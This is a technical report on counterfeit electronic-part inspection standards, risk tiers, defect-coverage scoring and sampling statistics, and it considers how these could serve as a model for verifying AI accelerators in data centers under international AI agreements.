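# Sampling inspection of electronic parts for counterfeits as a precedent for inspecting AI chips

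## Counterfeit chips, the standards against them, and the proposal to inspect AI chips

A counterfeit electronic part is a component, most often a microchip, whose identity, origin, history or performance someone has knowingly misrepresented. Aerospace and defense companies have been finding such parts in their supplies for about twenty years, and specialized laboratories now test for them. The laboratories handle parts in lots. A lot is a group of parts of the same type, maker and date code that arrived together. Technicians inspect the lot visually and run X-ray, chemical, electrical and destructive tests on a sample of it. The sample's results determine what happens to the rest of the lot.

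Since 2023 several AI governance researchers have proposed similar inspections for AI accelerators, the processor modules on which companies train and run large AI models. If governments agreed to limit AI training, inspectors would visit data centers and would need to check that the chips in the racks are what their owner declares. Inspecting electronic parts for counterfeits is probably the most similar work that anyone does routinely.

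### How counterfeits get into aircraft and weapons

Counterfeit chips usually enter the supply chain after the genuine part becomes obsolete. An airliner or a missile system stays in service for decades, while a chip maker may drop a product after a few years. Once the manufacturer and its authorized distributors have sold their stock, a repair depot that needs more of the part can pay for a redesign or buy from an independent distributor, a trader with no contract with the manufacturer. Shortages also push buyers to independent distributors, even for parts still in production. The Center for Advanced Life Cycle Engineering at the University of Maryland (CALCE, 2022) identifies obsolescence and shortages together as the counterfeiter's opportunity.

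Raw material for counterfeits is plentiful. Das (2026), in *CALCE/SMTA Counterfeit Symposium in its Twentieth Year*, traced it to scrap from the plants that package and test chips, unauthorized parts leaking from manufacturers and distributors, and parts that recyclers pull off discarded boards. Some are sold as they are, and others are resurfaced and relabeled first. Depots, contract manufacturers, brokers and integrators trade with one another, and any of them can take in a bad part and pass it on.

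The workmanship of counterfeits varies a great deal. One of Das's examples is a chip sold as an AD826 amplifier. Its X-ray image did not match that of a real AD826, and it looked like a reject from another company's assembly line. Counterfeiting is also no longer confined to single chips. A recent example is a whole network card, photographed beside a genuine one.

The Electronic Components Industry Association has urged companies not to buy on the gray market, according to Read in *ECIA Calls on Industry to Uphold Authorized Channel Standards*. That advice is sound for parts still in production, but it does little to help a depot that needs a part no authorized seller stocks any more.

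### Seven ways to misrepresent a part

The main testing standard is AS6171, from the engineering standards body SAE International. *SAE AS6171* (Azarian, 2022), a briefing by the chair of the committee that writes the standard, lists seven types of counterfeit. The examples below are typical cases.

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Recycled | A worker desolders a chip from a scrapped circuit board, cleans it and sells it as new. |
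| Remarked | Someone sands off the label of a commercial-grade chip and prints a military-grade number on it. |
| Overproduced | A contract factory makes 12,000 chips on an order for 10,000 and sells the surplus itself. |
| Out-of-specification or defective | Chips that failed the maker's final test leave the scrap bin and reappear as good stock. |
| Forged documentation | A broker attaches a fake certificate tracing the parts to the original maker. |
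| Cloned | A factory copies another company's design and sells the copy under that company's name. |
| Tampered | Someone adds a circuit that disables the chip when a certain signal arrives. |

These types overlap. For example, a recycled chip usually needs remarking before anyone will buy it. In most types, the silicon comes from a legitimate maker, but its history, grade or paperwork is falsified. An overproduced chip may be physically identical to an authorized one. Only clones and tampered parts necessarily contain a circuit that the original maker did not put there, and these two types matter most for AI chips.

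Laboratories call a part "suspect" when it shows signs of being counterfeit but they have not yet confirmed the fraud. Many of these signs can be recognized only by comparison, so laboratories prefer to examine the suspect part alongside an authentic one that they can trace to the original manufacturer. For example, Das shows a counterfeit Motorola microcontroller with the number MC68360CZP25L and no country of origin. It looks normal until compared with the authentic unit, which has a different number and names a country. A trustworthy reference for an obsolete part can be as hard to find as the part itself.

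An inspector of accelerators would find this easier, at least while the model is in production and the manufacturer will supply reference units and the matching firmware (the low-level software that starts and controls a chip). But a match shows only that two units are the same. Azarian points out that a hidden circuit can be added at any stage, including at the supplier of a licensed design block or the factory that makes the wafers. An alteration made that early would also be in the reference unit.

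### The American legal response

After a Senate investigation into counterfeits in military equipment, Congress passed Section 818 of the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2012. It made defense contractors responsible for detecting and avoiding counterfeit electronic parts, and barred them from billing the government for those parts or the resulting repairs. It also required contractors to buy from original manufacturers and their authorized dealers where possible, and to report suspect parts.

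Two clauses in the Pentagon's procurement rules carry this out. Under DFARS 252.246-7007, larger contractors must run a system for detecting and avoiding counterfeits, with "risk-based" policies (quoted in Azarian). Under DFARS 252.246-7008, contractors must first try to buy from the manufacturer or an authorized supplier. A contractor that has to buy elsewhere must tell the government and take responsibility for inspecting and authenticating the parts according to industry standards, which gives force to voluntary documents such as AS6171. Azarian cites a 2013 instruction telling officials to balance the risk from counterfeits against the cost of countermeasures and their effect on military readiness, so the Pentagon does not ask for maximum testing.

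The rules are still expanding. *The Tectonic Shift in Electronic Supply Chain Assurance* (Cohen, 2026) describes a proposed rule that would bar the Pentagon from buying products with certain circuit boards from prohibited makers. Cohen expects similar rules for the parts mounted on those boards, but runs a company that sells component inspection and so has an interest in that forecast.

### Which standard applies to whom

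SAE International has separate counterfeit-parts standards for different kinds of companies that handle parts. *AS5553E Counterfeit Electrical, Electronic, and Electromechanical (EEE) Parts* (2025) applies to companies that buy parts and build them into equipment, including repair shops. It is the November 2025 revision of a standard that dates from 2009. *AS6081A* (2023) applies to independent distributors and covers finding reliable sources, controlling suspect parts and reporting them. *AS6496A* (2024) is the current edition of the standard for distributors with the manufacturer's authorization. Almost none of it applies to a firm that has this authorization but resells parts outside it.

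Test laboratories follow AS6171, a general document with numbered supplements, one for each family of tests. Under SAE International's *AS6171 Test Methods Standard* (2016), testing is for parts with an unknown chain of custody, parts from brokers and independent distributors, and parts that give some other reason for concern. Parts that come directly from a trustworthy authorized supplier, with traceability to the maker, are exempt. Testing can find signs of fraud, but according to the 2016 text, "No amount of testing can confirm an item as authentic." Only an unbroken chain of custody back to the manufacturer can do that.

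The current edition of the general document, SAE International's *Test Methods Standard* (2018), or AS6171A, has been under revision since at least 2022. In April 2026 Das reported that several of the new supplements were ready and awaiting a coordinated release, but that the one on scoring a set of tests was still in development and had not gone to a vote. Speakers presented the updates to the industry at a symposium in late June, according to CALCE's *2026 Counterfeit Parts and Materials Symposium at College Park* (2026). The symposium also offered a full-day course on their impact, but the course description in CALCE's *Symposium on Counterfeit Parts and Materials* (2026) still lists the ten test methods of 2016. An undated catalogue page from a reseller lists SAE International's *Techniques for Suspect/Counterfeit EEE Parts Detection by External Visual Inspection* (2017) as the current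 edition of that supplement. It is unclear whether SAE has released the revision since the symposium.

The revision's changes are better known. Azarian's 2022 list included a modified sampling plan, different accreditation rules for subcontracted laboratories, and coverage of tampered parts and assemblies, which the earlier text had left out. Several new supplements add finer instruments for analyzing surfaces and materials. Two others are directly relevant to accelerators. AS6171/23 covers assemblies, such as accelerators. AS6171/16 covers "netlist assurance," in which analysts start with a netlist recovered from a physical chip, listing its circuit elements and the connections between them, and search it for behavior that the design should not have. Das reports that the ballot on AS6171/16 closed with no votes against.

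### What an accelerator is made of

Most of the parts discussed in the counterfeit literature are small, with one piece of silicon in a plastic or ceramic package and a few dozen or a few hundred metal contacts. An AI accelerator is much more complicated.

An AI chip has one or more processor dies at its center, which are pieces of silicon that do the computing. Nvidia's Blackwell generation, announced in 2024, has two large dies side by side with 208 billion transistors in total. Stacks of memory sit around the processor dies, each made of eight or more thin memory dies with vertical wires running through them. The processor dies and memory stacks sit on an interposer, a thin layer of very fine wiring that carries data between them. The interposer sits on a thicker substrate, which spreads the connections out to a size a circuit board can handle. In some designs a metal lid covers all this,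 while in others the silicon is bare inside a stiffening frame and the cooler presses directly on it.

The finished package goes onto a board the size of a large paperback, along with dozens of power components, connectors and a few small auxiliary chips, one of which is usually a flash memory that holds firmware. The processor die also has permanent storage, such as tiny fuses that the manufacturer sets at the factory, which can hold the device's identity and cryptographic keys. A typical server contains eight of these boards, plus other controllers with their own firmware.

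An inspector has many places to look, because someone who wanted to change an accelerator's behavior could alter a processor die, replace an auxiliary chip or rewrite the flash memory. An X-ray image that reveals a replaced chip may not reveal an altered die or rewritten memory.

### The proposals to inspect AI chips

The idea of inspecting accelerators comes from arms control. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) considers treaties on the training of large models, such as one requiring training to stop when a model's skill at cyberattacks reaches a certain level. Mechanisms on the chips would help verify compliance, and inspectors would check that those mechanisms were present and intact. An appendix discusses how to detect tampering with chips at known locations, as part of a scheme with at least three layers of defense.

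Baker roughly estimates that such inspections would cost about as much as states already accept for nuclear safeguards, or less. This depends on first developing ways to check the hardware that are secure, affordable and protect the owner's secrets, which Baker lists among the preparations still to be made.

Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes a mechanism of the kind Baker had in mind. Firmware on each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights in its memory. Inspectors would later retrieve the snapshots from a sample of chips, and the owner would have to document the training run behind each one. A sample is enough because a very large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks and leaves traces on many of them. However, a chip whose firmware skips the snapshots has a clean record, so inspectors have to establish that the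 chip and its firmware are genuine before relying on that record.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) reviews ten verification methods, including data center inspections. Inspectors would estimate a site's size and check that its hardware complied with any agreement. Wasil and colleagues add that inspectors probably could not detect forbidden training this way unless the chips kept logs of their activity, which raises Shavit's difficulty again. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart put more weight on physical access. They argue that many of the ideal technical solutions do not exist yet, and that inspectors on site can often make up for their absence.

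Baker found no known major failures in the strongest nuclear verification systems, but an earlier system, designed mainly around declared facilities, repeatedly missed secret ones. All these schemes could fail in the same way, because even perfect inspection of the accelerators at a declared site would not reveal whether there were others elsewhere.

### What the inspector would look for, and in whose building

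At the declared site, the inspector would look for tampering, cloning and swapped firmware. Tampering could involve a hidden circuit or a replaced component that defeats the reporting mechanism. A cloned module carries the right name and serial number but contains an unauthorized copy of the chip without the mechanism. Azarian thinks effective clones of this kind would take the resources of a state, but the parties to a treaty are states. With swapped firmware, authentic hardware runs software that the manufacturer did not issue or that the agreement does not allow. This is likely to be the cheapest of the three because it requires no chip factory.

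Of these, the published AS6171 was written to address only cloning. Its tests may happen to reveal tampering, but the scoring method in SAE International's *AS6171/1 Suspect/Counterfeit Test Evaluation Method* (2016) leaves out tampered devices. The committee's draft list of tampering defects includes unexpected firmware operation, unexpected software code, altered netlists and changes to the die. Swapped firmware counts as tampering on that list, so the revision is at least a step toward what an AI inspector needs.

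Inspecting AI chips differs from inspecting parts for counterfeits more in its setting than in its technology. A parts buyer inspects goods it already holds. It can cut open as many as it is willing to pay for, and it can return the lot or refuse to pay if it dislikes what it finds. The seller is out for profit, so a forgery is worth making only if it costs less than the part would sell for. That keeps most forgeries fairly crude.

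An inspector of AI chips would examine working equipment owned by the party under suspicion. Each accelerator costs tens of thousands of dollars, may be in the middle of a job, and may hold model weights that the owner regards as a commercial or state secret. The owner would be present and would have had months to prepare. An owner trying to conceal a forbidden training run also isn't limited, as a counterfeiter is, to spending less than the part's resale price.

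AI chip inspection also differs from counterfeit inspection in the period of custody it examines. AS6171 exempts parts that come straight from an authorized source, and most accelerators in a large data center will have arrived that way, with their paperwork in order. The inspector of AI chips is concerned with what the owner did with them afterwards.

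## Deciding how much testing a lot needs

CALCE's *Counterfeit Mitigation* (2017) lists 31 tests for finding counterfeit parts under AS6171, from checking labels to reconstructing a chip's whole circuit. Running all of them on every lot would cost too much, so AS6171 bases the amount of testing on the harm a counterfeit could do and the likelihood of receiving one. It also includes a score for how well a chosen set of tests covers the known signs of counterfeiting.

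### Scoring the risk

An engineer at the company that will use the part starts by scoring three risks. Product risk measures the harm if the finished equipment fails. On the scale that CALCE reproduces, the product risk score is 70 points if a failure could kill someone or destroy a ship or aircraft, 50 for severe injury or major damage, 30 for minor injury or degraded operation, and 10 if a failure would only require an unscheduled repair. Component risk measures what happens to the equipment if the part stops working completely. Supplier risk reflects how likely the seller is to deliver a counterfeit. A good record lowers this score, but never to zero for a seller the manufacturer has not authorized.

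The engineer adds the three scores, then adjusts the total for redundancy in the equipment, how easily the part can be tested, how hard it is to find, and past reports of problems with it. The adjusted total puts the part in one of five tiers. Each tier has a target confidence, which is how sure the engineer should be that the tests would detect any given sign of counterfeiting.

| Tier | Adjusted risk score | Target confidence |
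|---|---|---|
| Very low | 0–70 | 35% |
| Low | 71–110 | 50% |
| Moderate | 111–150 | 65% |
| High | 151–170 | 80% |
| Critical | Over 170 | 90% |

Suppose an airline needs a chip for a flight computer. Product risk is 70 points, and the engineer gives the component 40 and the supplier 35, for a total of 145, which is in the moderate tier. If the chip is also obsolete and other buyers have reported counterfeits of it, another 10 points would move it to the high tier.

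CALCE reasonably calls the method semi-quantitative. Expected harm is the probability of a bad event multiplied by its severity, but AS6171 adds the two. Switching to a less reliable supplier therefore adds as many points for a part in a missile as for one in an office printer. The total helps different engineers treat similar parts consistently, but it doesn't estimate expected harm.

An inspector of AI accelerators could keep the idea of tiers but would need different scores. Custody risk would have to replace supplier risk, since the suspect is the owner rather than the seller. Product risk would be the harm from missing a forbidden training run. Nearly every accelerator in a large declared cluster would get the same score, so the tiers would barely distinguish chips within one building. They might be more useful for deciding which sites to inspect most thoroughly.

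### The default tests and their order

The laboratory often doesn't know where the parts will go. PJLA's *AS6171 Working Document* (2023), a checklist for people who assess laboratories for accreditation, makes the moderate-risk tests the minimum when the customer doesn't specify a risk tier. Azarian lists ten moderate-risk tests for complex active parts, which include most microchips.

| Test | What it looks for |
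|---|---|
| General visual inspection of the whole lot | Wrong labels, packaging or date codes |
| Detailed visual inspection of a sample | Scratches, damaged contacts, traces of old markings |
| Remarking test | Printing that someone has added later |
| Resurfacing test | A coating that hides a sanded surface |
| Dimensions | A package of the wrong size |
| X-ray fluorescence of the contacts | The wrong metal finish |
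| X-ray fluorescence of other materials | Materials the maker does not use |
| Decapsulation and internal inspection | A wrong or damaged die |
| Two-dimensional radiography | Missing wires or a wrong internal layout |
| Direct-current electrical test at room temperature | Electrical values outside the specification |

The electrical test is in the default set because some bad parts look fine. *AS6171 Comparison to AS6081*, a 2017 paper from the test laboratory ACT, gives the example of factory rejects. These carry the maker's real markings and may show nothing wrong until they fail an electrical measurement. AS6081, the distributors' standard, did not require electrical testing at the time. ACT sells these tests, but its reasoning on this point is sound.

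Higher tiers add more tests. CALCE shows nine example sets of tests for complex active parts, spread over the five tiers. All nine include general visual inspection and two-dimensional radiography. Only one includes a simple comparison of the chip's design with a reference, and none includes the more thorough comparisons of layout and function, which are the tests most likely to find an altered circuit.

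Within a set, the laboratory starts with the tests that are cheap, effective and easy to perform, and builds on their results. When it finds a suspect part, it tells the customer, who can pay for more evidence or reject the lot. This order saves money on bad lots, because crude forgeries fail before the expensive tests, but not on good lots, which go through the entire set.

An inspector of accelerators would expect most units to be genuine, so the order of tests would save less. Visual inspection comes first for counterfeits because relabeling a chip tends to leave marks on the outside. Rewriting firmware leaves no such marks, so a better first step for accelerators might be attestation, in which the device produces a cryptographically signed report of its identity and firmware.

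### Counterfeit defect coverage

AS6171/1, the supplement on scoring, lists 69 "defects", meaning observable signs that a part may be counterfeit. According to Azarian, they include faint traces of an earlier marking, broken internal wires and wrong materials. Only some defects apply to any one type of part, and counterfeit defect coverage is the average confidence of detecting those that do.

The calculation starts from a table with a row for each defect and a column for each test. Each cell holds the confidence that the test will detect the defect in a part that has it. If $c_{ij}$ is the confidence for test $i$ and defect $j$, the combined confidence for that defect over $n$ tests is

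$$C_j = 1-(1-c_{1j})(1-c_{2j})\cdots(1-c_{nj})$$

and the coverage over $m$ defects is

$$\text{CDC}=\frac{C_1+C_2+\cdots+C_m}{m}.$$

The first formula multiplies the chances that each test misses the defect and subtracts the result from one. CALCE describes this step only in words, but its published results fit the formula. In its low-risk example, several defects have a combined confidence of 2.5%, 15% or 37.5%, probably because a single test accounts for each. Others have 4.9%, 39.1% or 46.9%. The formula gives 4.9% for two tests at 2.5%, 39.1% for tests at 2.5% and 37.5%, and 46.9% for tests at 15% and 37.5%. Adding the confidences would have given 5%, 40% and 52.5%.

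A defect is "not covered" if its combined confidence is zero, and "under-covered" if its combined confidence is above zero but below the tier's target. The example below uses invented numbers and the low tier's target of 50%. "Programming state" means whether a programmable chip is blank or already contains code.

| Defect | Visual inspection | Radiography | Electrical test | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
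| Sanding marks | 80% | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| Wrong die | 0% | 40% | 10% | 46% |
| Missing wire | 0% | 90% | 60% | 96% |
| Wrong programming state | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

For the wrong die, radiography misses 60% of cases and the electrical test misses 90% of those, so together they miss 54% and detect 46%. The last column averages 55.5%, which is above the target even though the wrong die is under-covered and the wrong programming state is not covered. Deleting the last row would raise the score to 74% without any change to the inspection.

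The same thing happens with real sets of tests. CALCE's low-risk example consists of four kinds of visual inspection, X-ray fluorescence of the contacts, and radiography. General visual inspection alone scores 17.6%. Adding detailed inspection of a sample raises the score to 41.34%, and the next three tests together add less than three points. Radiography, the only one of the six tests that shows the inside of the package, brings the total to 54.32%.

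This is above the 50% target, yet 14 defects remain uncovered, including every out-of-specification electrical value and the programming state. Confidence for a wrong die is only 37.5%. CALCE also breaks the score down by type of counterfeit, giving about 53% for recycled parts but only 4.57% for clones. A moderate-risk set should do better on clones because it includes opening some packages. Azarian lists removing the breakdown by type among the planned changes, which would be a loss for anyone worried mainly about clones.

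The chance of catching a counterfeit part can be higher or lower than the coverage score. A badly made counterfeit has several defects, and detecting any one of them may be enough to expose it. If a part has three defects, each with an independent 50% chance of detection, the laboratory has an 87.5% chance of detecting at least one. A careful forgery may have only one defect, which the tests are very unlikely to detect. The score also doesn't account for the chance that the laboratory's sample contains no counterfeits.

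The formula's weakest point is its assumption that the tests fail independently. If someone restores a chip's surface well enough to pass one visual test, the chip will probably pass the others too. Multiplying the chances of a miss then makes the set of tests look more effective than it is. An owner who knows the tests in advance, as a data center operator might, could prepare for all of them together.

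### Experts supplied the confidence figures

The confidence figures started as expert judgments. CALCE calls them "consensus data" collected by the committee that writes AS6171. *CVAT*, an Auburn University page about software that supplements the standard, describes experienced professionals rating how well each test could detect each defect. The values 2.5%, 15% and 37.5% recur in CALCE's results and look like the midpoints of rating bands such as 0–5%, 5–25% and 25–50%. If so, the two decimal places in a score of 54.32% mean very little.

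Auburn has since added measurements from several established laboratories, which received comparable samples of authentic and suspect parts and recorded which defects they found with each test. The results showed whether a test could detect a defect at all and how likely a laboratory was to detect it. Users of the software can choose the experts' ratings alone or a weighted mix of ratings and measurements.

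That is an improvement, but in 2022 Azarian still listed unbiased data on the tests' effectiveness as one of the field's needs. Das reported in April 2026 that the committee had updated the defect definitions and coverage figures for the next edition of AS6171/1.

### Choosing tests on a budget

With a table of confidences and a price for each test, a computer can look for the best set of tests. SAE International's AS6171/1 describes this procedure as maximizing coverage within limits on cost and time. If the best set within those limits scores too low, the user relaxes the limits and tries again. The procedure is available for every tier except critical, where the aim is to get as much coverage as possible.

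In the example above, suppose that visual inspection costs $200, radiography $300 and the electrical test $600. With $500 to spend, the best choice is visual inspection and radiography, which together score 52.5%. Adding the electrical test would raise the total cost to $1,100 and the score by only three percentage points.

Thirty-one tests allow more than two billion combinations. Auburn University's *CVAT Tool* searches them using branch and bound, which builds sets one test at a time and discards a whole group of sets once it can show that none could beat the best set found so far. Users can enter their own confidence figures and require some tests to come with others. For example, detailed visual inspection requires general visual inspection.

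The tool also has a frequency weight for each defect, so common defects can count for more. Weights based on reported cases would favor defects that laboratories already know how to find. CALCE studied reports of 671 suspect or defective parts up to August 2015 and found that surface defects were the most common. But inspectors look at surfaces first, and the reports leave out any hidden circuits that no one noticed.

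Any such search depends on the list of defects it starts from. Suppose the laboratory in the example could also read out a chip's contents for $300 and detect a wrong programming state 90% of the time. With $800 to spend, the search would add this test to the first two and reach 75%. If the list left out programming state, the new test would add nothing to the score, so the search would never choose it.

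### Ten kinds of tampering

Because the published editions of AS6171 leave tampered parts out, a test that could find only tampering has no value in the score.

The committee's draft list of tampering defects, as Azarian described it in 2022, has ten classes. Two concern the circuit: an unexpected or altered netlist, and a modification to the die's hardware. Three concern code: unexpected software functions or performance, unexpected software code, and unexpected firmware operation. Two concern the test circuits that manufacturers build into chips, which an attacker might exploit or which might give unexpected results. The other three are unintended communication, unexpected security vulnerabilities, and unexpected emissions or signatures.

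The last class includes changes in a part's electromagnetic radiation, magnetic characteristics, power use or heat. It could be useful for AI chips because an inspector can take some of these measurements without opening anything.

The revision partly covers these classes. Das announced a June 2026 symposium panel on a new release with "tampered defect coverage", and the supplement on netlist assurance addresses altered circuits. There has been less progress on code. In 2022 Azarian mentioned a proposed method called digital content assurance and a possible future one for checksums, which are short values computed from a file to show whether it has changed. Neither is among the new supplements that Das listed in April 2026. The scoring supplement was still unfinished then, so it isn't clear how many of the ten classes will get confidence figures.

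### A coverage table for accelerators

A table for AI accelerators would need some of the old rows and several new ones. The rows below are a first sketch that draws on the committee's classes and Shavit's proposed snapshot mechanism.

| Defect | Possible test | Basis for a confidence figure |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced or added component on the board | Visual inspection and radiography beside a reference unit | Experience with other counterfeit parts |
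| Cloned processor die | Decapsulation and comparison with a reference die | Expert ratings for wrong dies in ordinary chips |
| Small change to a processor die | Recovery and analysis of the netlist | None at this scale |
| Altered firmware | Readout with the inspector's own equipment | None yet, but trials would be cheap |
| Copied identity keys | Cryptographic challenge and physical comparison | None yet |
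| Hidden communication | Measurement of emissions | None yet |
| Disabled snapshot mechanism | A known training job with predictable snapshots | None until someone builds the mechanism |

The row for small changes to a die will be the hardest to fill. *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* calls comprehensive inspection of a finished chip infeasible and cites earlier work in which attackers at the chip factory could evade the existing checks. Measuring how often inspectors find such changes would also require manufacturing altered chips, which is very expensive for an advanced processor.

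A trial with altered firmware would be much easier to run. A researcher could load altered firmware onto some ordinary accelerators, mix them with untouched ones and ask several teams to find them, much as the laboratories in Auburn's trial examined authentic and suspect parts. The result would depend on the attackers' skill, so the people altering the firmware would need to try hard to avoid detection.

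For AI chips, the lowest confidence in the table would also be a better summary than the average. An average makes some sense for a parts buyer, who deals with many counterfeiters of varying skill. A data center owner needs only one method that works, and would choose the one that inspectors are least likely to detect. A row without evidence should therefore count as zero until someone has tested it.

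## Forming lots and drawing the sample

A coverage score measures how well a set of tests detects a counterfeit part when the part is tested. Whether a counterfeit part is tested depends on how the laboratory groups the parts into lots and which parts it selects.

### Why laboratories split mixed date codes

Testing a few parts is informative about the rest only if they are all alike. A chip maker can make them alike by processing them the same way. The Defense Logistics Agency's *MIL-PRF-38535M*, the US military's general specification for microchips, requires identical processing for all the wafers in a wafer lot. A maker may run some of them on a parallel machine only if it has statistical evidence that the machines' results agree.

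A buyer on the open market has no process records and must judge a lot by what can be observed. Under *Verification of Authenticity* (2020), the defense electronics company Curtiss-Wright's procedure for parts from independent distributors, the parts should arrive in one shipment, carry identical lot and date codes, and look identical to the naked eye. They should also show signs of the same handling and storage, and have kept their positions relative to each other, for example by staying on one reel.

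The date code records when the manufacturer processed the part, usually as a year and week, so 0524 means the 24th week of 2005. Mixed codes in a shipment mean the stock came from more than one production run, and perhaps from more than one previous owner. Splitting the shipment by date code makes comparisons between parts more precise. The counterfeit parts plan of NASA's Langley Research Center notes that X-ray images normally vary somewhat between date codes but not within one. A different internal metal frame is therefore suspicious among parts that share a date code, though unremarkable in a mixed shipment.

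Splitting a shipment into lots also helps a laboratory find fakes with a small sample. Suppose a shipment contains 900 genuine parts with one date code and 100 fakes with another. If the laboratory opens three parts at random from the whole shipment, all three will be genuine about 73% of the time. If it opens three from each date code, three of the six will be fakes.

Parts with the same date code may not share an origin, because a counterfeiter can resurface chips from many scrapped boards and print the same code on all of them. Even accurate date codes can group parts from different lots. Curtiss-Wright's sample report describes 100 processors with one date code and two lot codes, of which the laboratory opened three. If each lot code covered half the processors and one of the two groups was fake, three random picks would miss the fake group about one time in eight.

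### Two published sampling plans

NASA Langley's plan, LPR 5320.1C, took effect in January 2025 and runs until January 2030. It covers parts for flight hardware and critical ground equipment. Each lot must have 10 to 1,000 parts, and a later delivery with the same date code counts as a new lot.

Curtiss-Wright's March 2020 procedure applies its sample sizes to each date code. Most of its test methods refer to AS6081. The original edition of that standard, SAE's *Fraudulent/Counterfeit Electronic Parts*, has its own lot sampling table.

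| Test | Curtiss-Wright, 10 or more parts | NASA Langley, 126 to 1,000 parts |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed visual inspection | 122 | All |
| Radiography | 45 | All |
| X-ray fluorescence of the contacts | 3 | 45 |
| Electrical test at room temperature | None | 125 |
| Electrical test at the temperature limits | None | 45 |
| Remarking test | 3 | Up to 5 |
| Decapsulation | 3 | Up to 5 |

When a date code has fewer parts than the sample size in the table, Curtiss-Wright's inspectors examine all of them. For one to nine parts, they inspect and X-ray every part but open only one. NASA's room-temperature electrical test covers every part in lots of up to 125, except those used up in other tests. At NASA's lowest risk level, the laboratory skips decapsulation and the electrical test at the temperature limits.

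NASA's plan requires nondestructive tests on far more parts, which makes sense for equipment that no one can repair after launch. The two plans require opening nearly the same number of parts per lot, because opening a part destroys it. NASA's limit on lot size adds some protection because the laboratory opens more parts from a large delivery. NASA would split a delivery of 3,000 chips with one date code into four sub-lots of 750, and the laboratory would open up to 20 chips instead of five.

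### The zero-acceptance plan

According to PJLA's checklist, AS6171's sampling plan takes its sample sizes from an appendix to MIL-PRF-38535 and sets the acceptance number, the number of bad parts allowed in the sample, at zero. A single suspect part is enough to halt testing. The plan uses separate tables for lots of more than 200 parts and lots of 200 or fewer. This makes sense because a sample size meant for thousands of parts could use up most of a lot of 60.

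The parent specification is more lenient. A chip maker may enlarge a sample once, after which a higher number of failures may be acceptable, and may resubmit some failed lots under tighter criteria. These allowances suit manufacturing defects, which are accidents that the maker can sometimes screen out. But a counterfeit in the sample shows that something is wrong with the source of the parts, even if a second sample is clean.

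AS6171's plan is not an acceptable quality level (AQL) plan, though some vendors' web pages describe it as one. EESemi's *LTPD*, a guide for semiconductor engineers, defines an AQL as the share of bad items at which a lot passes inspection 95% of the time. For an AQL of 1% and a lot of 501 to 1,200 parts, the guide's table calls for testing 80 parts and accepting the lot if no more than two are bad, a rule that would not suit anyone checking for counterfeits.

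The other kind of plan starts from a lot tolerance percent defective (LTPD), the share of defective parts at which the buyer will reject the lot 90% of the time. EESemi's LTPD table comes from older military specifications, including the predecessor of MIL-PRF-38535. With an acceptance number of zero, meaning that one defective part in the sample is enough to reject the lot, the table requires a sample of 45 parts for an LTPD of 5%, 116 for 2% and 231 for 1%.

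The standards organization ASTM (2009) considers LTPD tables best suited to lots that a buyer purchases occasionally and judges one at a time, which fairly describes buying from a parts broker. ASTM (2009) warns in its standard on AQL plans that an AQL alone does not give the chance of accepting any individual lot.

Quality Digest, a trade magazine, cautions against assuming that a zero-acceptance plan protects the buyer better at the LTPD than a plan that allows some bad parts. In EESemi's table, a buyer who tests 45 parts and allows no bad ones will reject a lot with 5% bad parts 90% of the time, and so will a buyer who tests 77 and allows one.

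The two plans do differ for cleaner lots. If 1% of the parts are bad, the zero-acceptance plan rejects the lot 36% of the time and the 77-part plan only 18%. The extra rejections are a drawback when inspecting for ordinary defects, since the supplier loses lots that were good enough, but they are welcome when inspecting for counterfeits.

A lot can contain bad items even when the sample has none. ASTM points out that any sampling plan depends on the buyer's willingness to accept lots that contain some bad items.

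### The chance of finding a bad part

Suppose a lot of $N$ parts contains $D$ bad ones. The laboratory draws $n$ parts at random and applies a test with sensitivity $s$, meaning that the test flags a bad part with probability $s$. If the test never flags a good part, the exact lot detection probability is

$$P = 1-\sum_{k=0}^{\min(n,D)} \frac{\binom{D}{k}\binom{N-D}{n-k}}{\binom{N}{n}}\,(1-s)^k .$$

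The fraction is the probability of drawing exactly $k$ bad parts, from what statisticians call the hypergeometric distribution. The last factor is the chance that the test misses all $k$ of them. With a perfect test, only the term for $k=0$ remains, and the formula becomes

$$P = 1-\frac{\binom{N-D}{n}}{\binom{N}{n}} .$$

If a laboratory samples 45 parts from a lot of 200 that contains two bad ones, the chance that the sample leaves out a particular bad part is 155/200. Given that, the chance that it also leaves out the other is 154/199. Multiplying these gives a 60% chance of missing both, so the laboratory finds at least one 40% of the time.

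When the sample is a small part of the lot, removing parts barely changes the mixture, and a simpler formula works. If $p$ is the share of bad parts, each part drawn has a chance $ps$ of being bad and setting off the test. The chance that this happens at least once in $n$ draws is

$$P \approx 1-(1-ps)^n .$$

| Test sensitivity | Parts tested | 1% bad | 5% bad | 10% bad | 50% bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
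| 100% | 3 | 3% | 14% | 27% | 88% |
| 100% | 45 | 36% | 90% | 99% | >99% |
| 100% | 122 | 71% | >99% | >99% | >99% |
| 50% | 3 | 1% | 7% | 14% | 58% |
| 50% | 45 | 20% | 68% | 90% | >99% |
| 50% | 122 | 46% | 95% | >99% | >99% |

The approximation never overstates the chance of detection. It understates it for small lots, where drawing good parts noticeably raises the share of bad ones among those left. For a sample of 122 parts from the lot of 200 above, the exact chance is 85%, while the approximation gives 71%. For the same sample size from a lot of 1,000 with ten bad parts, the exact chance is 73%.

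For large lots, the number of parts tested matters much more than the percentage of the lot tested. The US Department of Defense's *Double Sampling Plan* (1991) is designed to reject lots with 10% or more bad items 90% of the time. Its first sample is 34 items for any lot between 401 and 10,000, and rises only to 40 for lots of up to 35,000.

Rearranging the approximate formula gives the sample needed for a chosen probability of detection:

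$$n \approx \frac{\ln(1-P)}{\ln(1-ps)} .$$

A laboratory with a perfect test must examine 45 parts to have a 90% chance of catching a lot in which 5% of the parts are bad, which is probably why 45 appears in both published plans. If the test detects only half of the bad parts examined, the laboratory must examine 91.

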